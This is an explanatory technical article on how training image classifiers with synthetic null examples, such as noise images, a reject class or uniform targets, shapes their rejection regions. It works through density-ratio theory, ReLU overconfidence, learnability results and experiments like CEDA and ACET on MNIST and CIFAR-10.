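# Training classifiers on synthetic null examples: noise, blended and generated inputs, and what the resulting rejection regions capture

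## What does it mean for a classifier to reject an input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as "cat" or "truck", or a scanned numeral as one of the digits 0 to 9. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network only on labelled examples of those classes. In use, the network also receives inputs that belong to none of them, such as a letter given to a digit reader or a frame of camera noise, and it still returns one of its classes.

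One remedy is to add null examples to the training data, which are inputs labelled as belonging to none of the classes. Some are real images of other things. Synthetic ones can be random noise, blends of training images, or the output of generative models, networks that produce new images resembling those they were trained on. Papers also call null examples outliers, negatives, rubbish, padding or known unknowns. A classifier's rejection region is the set of all inputs it declines to assign to a class, and null examples are meant to give that region a useful shape.

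### Why every input gets a label

Write $N$ for the number of classes. For an input $x$ the network computes $N$ numbers called logits, $l_1(x), \dots, l_N(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into positive scores that sum to 1:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{l_k(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and so the highest logit. The region for class $c$ is the set of inputs for which $l_c$ is the largest logit. Ties aside, every input has one largest logit, so the $N$ regions fill the whole input space, and every possible grid of pixel values falls in one of them. Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, call this the closed-set assumption of the softmax layer.

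Meaningful images take up very little of that space. Spigler (2017) points out in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* that drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a recognisable picture. Yet each draw falls in some class's region. In Spigler's example, a linear classifier trained only on the digits 0 and 6 labels a 9 as a 6 and a picture that looks like static as a 0.

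Softmax can give a strange input a high winning score because it depends only on the differences between logits. Three logits of 11, 7 and 7 give the winner 96%, and so do logits of 1, −3 and −3, although the second set shows little evidence of any class. In a linear classifier, the gap between two logits grows as an input moves away from the boundary between their classes, so confidence tends to approach 100% far from all the training data.

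Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, ran into this problem while building a reader for handwritten US postal codes at AT&T Bell Laboratories. One of their images contained a 5 whose top stroke was detached from its body. People looking at the body alone judge it a poor 5, but its softmax score for "5" was close to 100%. Softmax gives the probability that the ink is a 5 assuming it is a digit, because the division that normalizes the scores removes the information about whether it is a digit at all.

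*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured the confidence of a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in its predicted digit was 91% on Gaussian noise, in which pixel values are drawn at random from a bell curve, and 86% on the real digits it misclassified.

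### Three ways to reject

The simplest method leaves training unchanged and sets a threshold $\theta$ on a confidence score, accepting $x$ if $\max_c S_c(x) \geq \theta$ and rejecting it otherwise. The right threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Denker and Burges imagined a postal customer who pays 1 dollar for each percent of the mail read correctly, charges 10 dollars for each percent misread, and charges nothing for rejected mail, which can go through the existing system. If the score were a calibrated probability $p$, accepting would earn money on average whenever $p > 10(1-p)$, or above about 91%. The noise images in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment have an average confidence of about 91%, roughly equal to this threshold.

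*AI-Based Multi Sensor Fusion for Smart Decision Making* distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to be unsure: the input may fall where classes overlap, or it may have features absent from its training data. The highest softmax score is low only where at least two logits are nearly equal, so a threshold on it rejects inputs in a band along the borders between classes. This handles ambiguous inputs, but it catches unfamiliar ones only when they happen to fall in the band, and exceptions are easy to find. Spigler searched for them with a convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) trained on MNIST, adjusting unrecognisable images step by step until the network accepted them as digits. With a threshold of 90%, all 200 attempts succeeded, after about 64 steps on average. Raising the threshold to 99% stopped only 1% of them.

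A reject class is an extra output, number $N+1$, that the classifier learns to choose for null examples. With the softmax now running over $N+1$ logits, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{reject}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{null}}\big[-\log S_{N+1}(z)\big]$$

where $y$ is the true class of $x$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the null examples count. Minimising it pushes up the score of the right class on real examples and the score of the extra output on null ones. The input space still has no gaps. It now has $N+1$ regions where it had $N$, and the null examples determine how far the new one extends.

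Digit readers needed a way to reject inputs decades ago. A system like the one described in *Reading Handwritten Digits* (Matan, Bromley and colleagues, 1992) has to cut a line of handwriting into pieces before it can read them, while the correct cuts are still unknown. In Denker and Burges's worked example, a five-digit code yielded 11 candidate pieces. The recogniser had to score all 11, though any one reading could use at most five. Denker and Burges gave it a junk category with a fixed output of −0.8, on a scale where the ordinary outputs normally ran from −1 to +1, so that each digit's output could be compared with the junk level. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (Bromley and Denker, 1993) added non-digits to the training set, and later methods of making null examples build on the same idea.

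The uniform target does without the extra output. It trains the classifier to spread its probability equally over the $N$ real classes whenever it receives a null example:

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{null}}\Big[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\log S_c(z)\Big]$$

The second bracket equals $\log N$ plus a measure of how far the scores are from equal (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution), so it is smallest when every $S_c(z) = 1/N$, which for a digit reader means 10% for each digit. Rejection still requires a threshold at test time, but training has lowered the scores that the threshold must reject. Outlier Exposure, which uses a large set of real, unrelated data as its null examples, trains towards the same target (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,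 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argued for the uniform target because a reject class makes the network do something unnatural, which is to gather inputs with little in common, such as letters, faces and static, into one region of its feature space (the internal representation from which it computes the logits). With the uniform target, a null example can share features with a real class as long as those features are weak. If the last layer has no constant terms, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature vector of zero makes all the logits zero and all the scores equal, which is what the loss favors for null examples.

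In their own experiment, they trained a small network on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as null examples, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, which was not in the training data. A network trained without the letters gave most Devanagari characters a high score for some digit. With the letters and a reject class, the network put most of the characters in the reject region, but it still placed many others among the digits, some with high scores. Training on letters helped the network reject characters from another script, though not enough, and the letters were real handwriting, much closer to Devanagari than noise would have been.

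### Near and far, content and style

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data for the known classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other source, especially a source that contains none of the known classes. Far OOD inputs, such as static given to a digit classifier, are clearly unlike the known classes, while near OOD inputs closely resemble them.

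One of the 11 pieces in Denker and Burges's postal code is about as close to a real digit as a null example could be. It joined the loose top stroke of the 5 to the 1 that followed, making a perfectly good 7 although nobody had written one. Training lowered the score for "7" on that piece while real 7s elsewhere in the data raised it, and Denker and Burges expected the score to settle below 100%. The theory of null examples as density ratios gives a formula for where it settles.

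Null training examples can still be far from the known classes when the null test cases are near them. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting images of data-centre hardware into 24 classes, takes its null training examples from pictures in which an automatic labeller found no data-centre hardware. Human annotators marked 2,061 of the test images as showing none of the classes. Of these, 1,605 (78%) are lookalikes to which the labeller had assigned a class. *E-Waste-Bench* recommends adding consumer devices, cables and similar hardware to the training negatives.

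Semantic shift is a change from the training data in what an input shows, while covariate shift is a change only in its style, quality or source. For most purposes, a digit reader should reject a letter Q written in the same pen and on the same paper as the training digits, which is a semantic shift, but should read a 7 written in white chalk on a blackboard, which is a covariate shift. A rejection rule that responds to ink and background could get both wrong and still do well on a test in which every OOD image also looks different from the training digits.

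### Measuring rejection

Researchers mostly report two numbers. Both start from a score that should be high for in-distribution inputs and low for OOD ones, such as the highest softmax score. Suppose a classifier produces these ten:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| OOD | 0.96, 0.85, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five in-distribution and five OOD scores form 25 pairs. The in-distribution scores 0.99 and 0.97 are each higher than all five OOD scores, 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than four, and 0.70 is higher than three. The in-distribution score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

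FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With five in-distribution scores, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.70. Two of the five OOD inputs (0.96 and 0.85) score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. If the lowest in-distribution score fell from 0.70 to 0.50, AUROC would drop only to 80%, while FPR95 would rise to 60%.

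Some papers swap the roles and report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs. That share is 60% for the original ten scores, so two papers can report different values of "FPR95" for the same classifier. Swapping the roles does not change AUROC.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident classifier can still have a high AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, yet it separated that noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because its confidence on real digits was usually higher still. Inputs that look less like digits to a person are not always easier for the network to separate from digits. The same network did better on handwritten characters from other alphabets (96%) than on Gaussian noise, and better again on uniform noise, where every pixel value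 is equally likely (99%). A high AUROC on one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence about performance on another kind, and even weaker evidence about performance on inputs that closely resemble the training data.

Neither number measures how many inputs a cautious classifier rejects or misclassifies. Spigler gives the trivial example of a classifier whose confidence is always below the threshold, which can never be fooled but also never accepts a real digit. Spigler's own method scales down confidence on inputs that a second network reconstructs poorly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it resisted every fooling attempt at a 99% threshold, but accuracy above that threshold was 65%, compared with 92% with no threshold.

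### Inputs that someone has altered

Spigler's fooling images were meaningless from the start. An adversarial example begins as a real image, which is then changed slightly to alter the classifier's output. According to Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, the image's meaning to human viewers stays the same.

The fast gradient sign method makes an adversarial example in a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $L$: $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, limits each pixel's total change from the original to $\epsilon$.

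Adversarial examples are relevant even if no attack is expected, because they show how close a class boundary is to ordinary images and in which directions. They also raise two questions about null examples that remain open even when the AUROC is good.

Training a classifier to reject null examples may not shrink the accepted region of each class towards the real members of that class. A network could learn to reject static by its speckle and still accept as "7" all the other inputs it accepted before, including many that are not 7s.

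Another question is whether the rejection boundary follows what the input shows. Towards Data Science's *Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks* reports that digit classifiers trained with scrambled and mixed digits as null examples rarely misclassified one digit as another after an adversarial change. Instead, they rejected the altered images, including some with modest changes that people could still read easily. That might be acceptable in mail sorting, where rejecting an envelope does little harm. But in those cases the boundary did not follow what the image shows, because the change that led to rejection left the digit readable.

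## What boundary should null examples produce in theory?

With unlimited training data and a network that could represent any function, the best classifier would depend only on how often real and null examples occur at each point of the input space. A short calculation gives its boundary.

### The ideal classifier

Let $p(x)$ be the density of real training data at input $x$, and $q(x)$ the density of null examples. Let $P(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a real input $x$ belongs to class $c$, and let $w$ be the weight of the null examples, written $\lambda$ in the losses above. At a single input, the reject-class loss is

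$$-\,p(x)\sum_{c=1}^{N} P(c \mid x)\log S_c(x)\;-\;w\,q(x)\log S_{N+1}(x)$$

The scores must sum to 1, and a sum of this form is smallest when each score is proportional to the number multiplying its logarithm. Those numbers add up to $p(x) + w\,q(x)$, so the ideal scores are

$$S_{N+1}(x) = \frac{w\,q(x)}{p(x) + w\,q(x)}, \qquad S_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,P(c \mid x)}{p(x) + w\,q(x)}$$

The reject score passes one half where $p(x)/q(x) = w$. The same ratio determines how to score the accidental 7 in Denker and Burges's postal code. If, after weighting, such images come from real 7s three times as often as from wrong cuts, the ideal score for "7" is 75%.

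With the uniform target, each class receives an equal share $w\,q(x)/N$ of the null weight. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the resulting scores:

$$S_c(x) = r(x)\,P(c \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{N}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + w\,q(x)}$$

Here $r(x)$ is one minus the ideal reject score. The null examples therefore affect both kinds of training only through the ratio $p/q$. Once $w$ is set, the choice of $q$ determines the boundary.

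Engineers were already adding artificial samples to one-class data as a rule of thumb when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) analyzed the practice in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They proved that the ideal classifier accepts exactly the inputs where the density of real data relative to the null distribution exceeds a fixed level. In their framework, the null distribution and the level together define what counts as an anomaly. They also warned that this justification covers only samples drawn from the null distribution and weighted according to the level, and that classifiers trained under other sampling plans may learn badly.

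### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the real data follow a standard normal distribution and the null examples are uniform on the interval $[-10, 10]$, with $w = 1$. The null density there is 0.05. The normal density exceeds 0.05 for $|x|$ below about 2.04, so the classifier accepts inputs in that range, which contains 95.8% of real inputs. The reject score is 11% at $x = 0$ and 92% at $x = 3$.

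At a weight of $w = 2$, the boundary moves in to 1.66 and the classifier accepts 90.4% of real inputs. At $w = 8$, the null examples outweigh the real data even at 0, so the classifier rejects the whole interval.

If we instead draw the null examples from $[2, 12]$, again with $w = 1$, their density is 0.1. This is greater than the normal density everywhere in that interval, so the boundary is at 2, and there is no boundary on the left.

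| | Null examples on [−10, 10] | Null examples on [2, 12] |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs accepted | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| Null examples accepted | 20.4% | 0% |
| Decision at −8 | reject | accept |
| Decision at 50 | accept | accept |

The one-sided classifier scores better on both measures when the test draws its OOD inputs from the same source as the null examples, but it accepts −8 as a typical real input. Both classifiers accept 50, because $q$ is zero there while the normal density is tiny but positive.

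Uniform noise over the whole input space at least puts null examples on every side of the real data. Steinwart and colleagues tried it on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, described by 12 features per hour. They trained a support vector machine to separate 4,000 real records from 10,000 points spread uniformly over the 12-dimensional box. At nearly every density level, this classifier made far fewer weighted errors than a one-class support vector machine trained without null examples, and it about matched a mixture of bell curves fitted to the data. The error measure also used the uniform distribution, and Steinwart and colleagues conceded that this might penalise the one-class method.

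Images have many more dimensions, and a uniform $q$ then leaves a loose boundary even in theory. In a toy dataset of 28 × 28 images, each of the 784 pixels varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of these images lie within a distance of 3.0 from the all-grey image. The ideal boundary against uniform noise is at a distance of 4.66, which encloses about $10^{150}$ times the volume. Weighting the null examples a thousand times as heavily only moves the boundary in to 4.64. Real images are not like this toy data, but the example shows that an ideal classifier can reject practically all noise and still accept a region vastly larger than its class.

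Bitterwolf and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the formula. When $q$ is constant, $r(x)$ ranks inputs in the same order as $p(x)$, so a classifier trained against uniform noise in effect estimates the density of the real data. Density estimates from generative models were already known to detect OOD images poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw little reason to expect that learning to tell photographs from noise would help a classifier detect photographs of other classes.

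### The same ratio, ranked differently

A reject class and a uniform target can still rank inputs differently, because the highest class score under the uniform target mixes $r(x)$ with the classifier's certainty about the class. With ten classes, an input with $r = 0.9$ that could equally belong to either of two classes gets a top score of 0.46. An input with $r = 0.5$ that could only belong to one class gets 0.55, although it is much more likely to be a null example. The reject score gives the better ranking when the test inputs resemble the null examples, but the class information may help when they do not.

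Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the uniform target with a reject class, using real photographs as null examples, and found almost no difference on average. Over five pairings of real and null data, mean FPR95 was 19.5% with the uniform target and 19.3% with a reject class, against 60.8% for ordinary training.

The results depended on $q$ more than the average shows. In one pairing, the known classes came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the null examples came from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection. When inputs were ranked by the reject score, the network wrongly accepted 0.05% of held-out OpenImages pictures but 72% of pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection to CIFAR-10 with different classes. A network with ordinary training did better on CIFAR-100, wrongly accepting 60%. Ranking inputs by the highest ordinary class score of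 the network trained with null examples lowered its figure from 72% to 55%, so the class information helped where the null examples did not.

### Beyond the reach of the training data

The formula for $r(x)$ is undefined where $p$ and $q$ are both zero, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a null distribution that covers the whole input space. In practice, even where the formula is defined, both densities may be too small to supply any examples, and the classifier's output then depends on how the network extrapolates.

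Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become fully confident as inputs move far from the training data in almost any direction.

Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The switching points cut the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Now start at the origin and keep walking in the direction of some input $x$. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, so after finitely many crossings the path reaches a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is

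$$l_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to that last region. As in any linear classifier, the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ then pulls steadily ahead, and its score approaches 100%. With a slope advantage of 0.2 over a single rival and equal constants, it reaches 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, a condition that ordinary training almost never violates. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the data. The problem is specific to the architecture and does not occur in a radial basis function network, where each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. Far from the data, all of that network's logits fade to zero and the scores become equal.

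Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of uniform noise images by a growing factor $\alpha$ until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. They did this 10,000 times for each network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also tested networks trained with ACET, a method that trains a network to score all classes equally on noise images and on the worst variants near them.

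| Trained on | Median $\alpha$, ordinary training | Median $\alpha$, ACET | Above 95% after clipping, ordinary | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Enough scaling always produced a confident prediction, regardless of how the network was trained. On CIFAR-100, the ACET network needed no more scaling than the ordinary one.

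Most of these scaled images are not valid pictures, because pixel values stop at 1. The theorem does not apply to a bounded space, where inputs cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The last two columns give the results after Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to the valid range. The ordinary networks stayed above 95% confidence on nearly all of them, so their overconfidence does not depend on impossible pixel values. ACET's overconfidence mostly disappeared, except on SVHN. Bounding the pixels is thus not enough to produce low confidence everywhere, though it makes it possible in principle. The clipped images are also an odd sample of the valid range, because at a factor of 28.1 about 96% of the pixels end up pure white.

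### Reject class or uniform target far from the data

Far from the data, a ReLU network trained toward a uniform target meets that target only if all $N$ logits have the same slope in every region that stretches to infinity. With a reject class, the reject logit only has to have the largest slope there. Exactly equal slopes are much less likely to occur by accident, which suggests that the reject class should extrapolate better.

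*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two dimensions. The real data formed two round clusters of standard deviation 1, centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. The paper counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD and drew the OOD test points uniformly from a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis. The two clusters take up about 0.6% of that square.

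They first placed the null examples close around the clusters. With the uniform target, the network still assigned many distant points to one of the two classes with high confidence. With a reject class, it rejected the OOD test points and formed a closed region around each cluster. Networks of other sizes behaved similarly. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, did too, but made fewer confident errors.

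They then spread the null examples over the whole square. Both methods separated the clusters from everything else, and neither was clearly better. This agrees with the formula, because $q$ was positive across the whole test area, so neither network had to extrapolate.

In this setting the reject class did better than Dhamija and colleagues' objection to it would suggest, but two clusters in a plane are much simpler than photographs. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that training with a reject class always closes the regions. They expect it to depend on how completely the null examples surround the data, and the generator they tried did not surround it completely. A ring of points is enough in a plane, but surrounding a class of images in hundreds of dimensions takes vastly more points.

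### What a classifier can learn without null examples

When null examples are hard to place, one alternative is to leave them out and infer the boundary from the real data. Learning theory gives fairly precise conditions for when this can work. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm that sees only in-distribution samples approaches the best achievable error as the number of samples grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of in-distribution and OOD sources.

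Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that OOD detection is not learnable if every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources is permitted. This is because, where the two sources overlap, the right decision depends on the density ratio, and samples from $p$ carry no information about $q$. *GradPCA* (2025) states more bluntly that for any detector and any in-distribution source, there is an OOD source on which the detector does no better than guessing.

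OOD detection is not always learnable, even when the sources never overlap. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of every class. Fang and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, it is not enough for OOD detection with non-overlapping sources. For fully connected networks and such sources, they found that OOD detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

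Digital images meet that condition because there are finitely many of them, about $10^{1888}$ for greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. A learner could memorise its training images and reject all others, and its error would eventually fall to zero. But to guarantee this for every source, it would need a number of samples comparable to the number of possible pictures.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the learnability requirement by letting the number of samples depend on the source, but non-overlap is still not enough to meet it. In their counterexample, real inputs lie between 0 and 1 but avoid one point, and every OOD input is at that point. A learner cannot identify the point from the real samples. If half of the test inputs are OOD, no learning rule can keep its expected error below 25% for every non-overlapping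 pair of real and OOD distributions.

A known gap between the real data and OOD inputs does help. If every OOD input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from the real data, a learner that knows $\tau$ can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. With enough examples, these balls cover the real data. If the real data also fit within a known diameter, a single sample size works for all sources. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar results without a gap for densities that cannot change too abruptly between nearby points.

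Even if we assume that the real data fill a convex region, a learner that accepts the smallest convex shape containing its samples can reject almost all the real data. This happens when nearly all the data lie on the rim of a disc, because the shape spanned by any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points.

These positive results mostly concern far OOD inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) include among the learnable cases images that differ clearly from the known classes in both content and style. They also extend the impossibility results to AUROC and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

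Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, studied a simpler version of the problem: recovering a region using only examples inside it. The safest guess is the intersection of all candidate regions that contain the samples. This guess is reliable when the candidates and all their finite intersections together have finite VC dimension. Intervals on a line meet this condition because intersecting them gives another interval, but half-planes don't, because intersecting them can give polygons with any number of sides.

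A learner that must return one of the original candidates has to meet a stricter condition. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it succeeds exactly when the candidates have finite VC dimension and the learner can always find a short list of candidates with two properties. Every candidate on the list contains all the samples, and any point that the samples do not force inside the region lies in only a small fraction of the listed candidates. The learner then picks from the list at random, and for some families of candidates no deterministic rule can replace the random choice.

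Null examples replace these geometric assumptions with an assumption about $q$. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) bounds the test error of a detector trained with null examples. Most of the bound shrinks with better training or more data, except for one term that measures how badly a classifier can do on the test's OOD inputs even when no classifier does better on the training mixture. Adding null examples from more classes can lower this term, and therefore the bound, but cannot raise it. The error itself may not fall. The proof also assumes that every null example lies outside the known classes, which is not true of the accidental 7.

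In a two-dimensional illustration by Yao and colleagues, null examples from 10 clusters left parts of the plane wrongly accepted, and null examples from 1,000 clusters left fewer such parts. The one-dimensional classifier with null examples on $[2, 12]$ shows the same persistent term in its simplest form. It does as well as any classifier on its training data, but it will still accept −8 however many more null examples come from that interval.

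## Does training on noise images work?

Noise images are easy to generate in unlimited numbers and almost never show a known class by accident. They work very well when an image has three pixels. With real images, the results depend on how the noise is made, how the network trains on it, and most of all which OOD images are in the test.

### Four recipes

The simplest way to make a noise image is to draw each pixel's value independently and uniformly between black and white. Roos chose this method for digits because it samples the whole input space, though sparsely.

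Randomly shuffling the pixels of a training image preserves their values but destroys their arrangement, so a network cannot use average brightness to distinguish the shuffled image from the original.

Both kinds of noise are still easy to spot because neighbouring pixels are unrelated, while in photographs they are usually similar. Hein and colleagues therefore made half of their noise images from permuted training images and half from uniform noise, then blurred them all with a Gaussian filter between 1 and 2.5 pixels wide. On uniform noise, even the narrowest filter raises the correlation between neighbouring pixels from 0 to about 0.78. It also cuts the standard deviation of the pixel values from 0.29 to about 0.08, so Hein and colleagues stretched each image's contrast to span 0 to 1 again.

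The fourth recipe adds Gaussian noise to a real image. The amount of noise controls how far the result lies from the original.

### Where noise succeeds

Roos built a problem small enough to map completely. Each image is a row of three pixels. Two neighbouring pixels form either a "down ramp", with values of about 2/3 and 1/3, or an "up ramp", with the values reversed. The remaining pixel is black. Every pixel varies randomly by up to 0.05. The valid images fill four small boxes, which together take up about 0.2% of the cube of possible inputs.

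A small convolutional network trained without null examples was nearly perfect after three passes of 1,000 samples each. Its two class regions filled the cube, and many points in the "up" region were close to real down ramps. Roos then replaced half of the training samples with uniform noise, labelled as a reject class. The network again learned the ramps early, and most of the 30 passes seem to have gone into shrinking the two regions. By the end, the regions fitted tightly around the real ramps, and the network rejected everything else in the cube.

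If those passes also had 1,000 samples each, the network saw about 15,000 noise images. Roughly 200 of them would have been just outside each box, within 0.1 of it at every pixel, so the network had plenty of examples showing where each class should end. Inside the boxes, the real images were about 500 times as dense as the noise, so the ideal reject score there is about 0.2%.

### Why 784 pixels are different

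An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, most of them close to pure black or pure white. Suppose that a digit is exactly black and white. A uniform noise pixel then differs from the digit's pixel by a squared amount that averages 1/3, whichever of the two colors the digit has there. The Euclidean distance between the two images is therefore about

$$\sqrt{784 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 16.2$$

The squared difference at each pixel has a variance of 4/45, which gives the distance between a noise image and a digit a standard deviation of 0.26. Nearly every noise image is therefore between 15.4 and 17 away from any given digit. An adversarial change of 0.2 per pixel moves an image by at most $0.2 \times \sqrt{784} = 5.6$.

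No feasible amount of uniform noise will sample the space near a digit. The chance that a noise image falls within 0.2 of a given digit at every pixel is $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, compared with about 3% for a ramp in the three-pixel problem.

Smoothing the noise or permuting a digit's pixels does not produce images much closer to the digits. Smoothed noise centred on mid-grey is still typically at least 14 away from a black-and-white digit. If one in eight of the digit's pixels is white, permuting them typically moves the image by about 13.

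Uniform noise is so far from the digits that a very crude rule can separate the two. About 80% of the pixels in a uniform noise image have values between 0.1 and 0.9, and a black-and-white digit has no such pixels. A network that learned to count these pixels could reject all the noise without otherwise changing its class regions. In line with this, Roos's digit networks trained with uniform noise as their only null examples resisted adversarial changes only slightly better than ordinary networks.

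### Low confidence on noise, and around it

In 2018, Hein and colleagues compared two ways of training on their smoothed noise. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network's highest class score on them:

$$L_{\text{CEDA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{noise}}\Big[\max_c \log S_c(z)\Big]$$

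The penalty is smallest when all the scores are equal, so CEDA has the same goal on noise as the uniform target.

The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), penalises the worst image in a small neighbourhood of each noise image:

$$L_{\text{ACET}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{noise}}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_c \log S_c(u)\Big]$$

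The condition under the first maximum keeps each pixel of $u$ within $\epsilon$ of the same pixel of $z$, and Hein and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. In training, they searched for the worst $u$ with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, so ACET takes about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. In the tests, they used a stronger search of 200 steps.

Neither method cost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the error was 8.9% with ordinary training, 8.9% with CEDA and 8.4% with ACET. The CIFAR-10 networks separated known from OOD images by their highest class score, with these AUROCs:

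| OOD test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the training recipe | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classroom photographs | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet photographs of dissimilar classes | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

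CEDA learned to reject its noise perfectly, with an average confidence of 10%, which is chance for ten classes. After the search altered each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, average confidence rose to 98.5%. The AUROC was 3.2%, meaning the altered noise scored higher than a real CIFAR-10 photograph in about 97% of pairs. The altered images still had no photograph-like structure. CEDA's rejection region therefore contained the noise but barely extended beyond it. ACET extended the region far enough to withstand the stronger search.

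Neither CEDA nor ACET helped on CIFAR-100. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10, the networks wrongly accepted about 72% of CIFAR-100 photographs, about the same as after ordinary training. On SVHN, the share wrongly accepted, measured the same way, fell from 78% to 15% with CEDA and 12% with ACET.

This pattern suggests that training on noise expands the rejection region around the noise but does little to tighten the boundaries around the known classes. In the density-ratio formula, $q$ is practically zero at an ordinary photograph, so the loss doesn't constrain the network's output there. The network may extrapolate well, as it did on SVHN, or not at all, as on CIFAR-100. SVHN's house-number pictures tend to be blurry and have large plain areas, so they may share simple features with smoothed noise, but Hein and colleagues did not test this. They did observe that confidence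 is harder to reduce on OOD images structured more like the training images.

Networks trained on other datasets fit this explanation fairly well:

| Known classes | OOD test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 88.3% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
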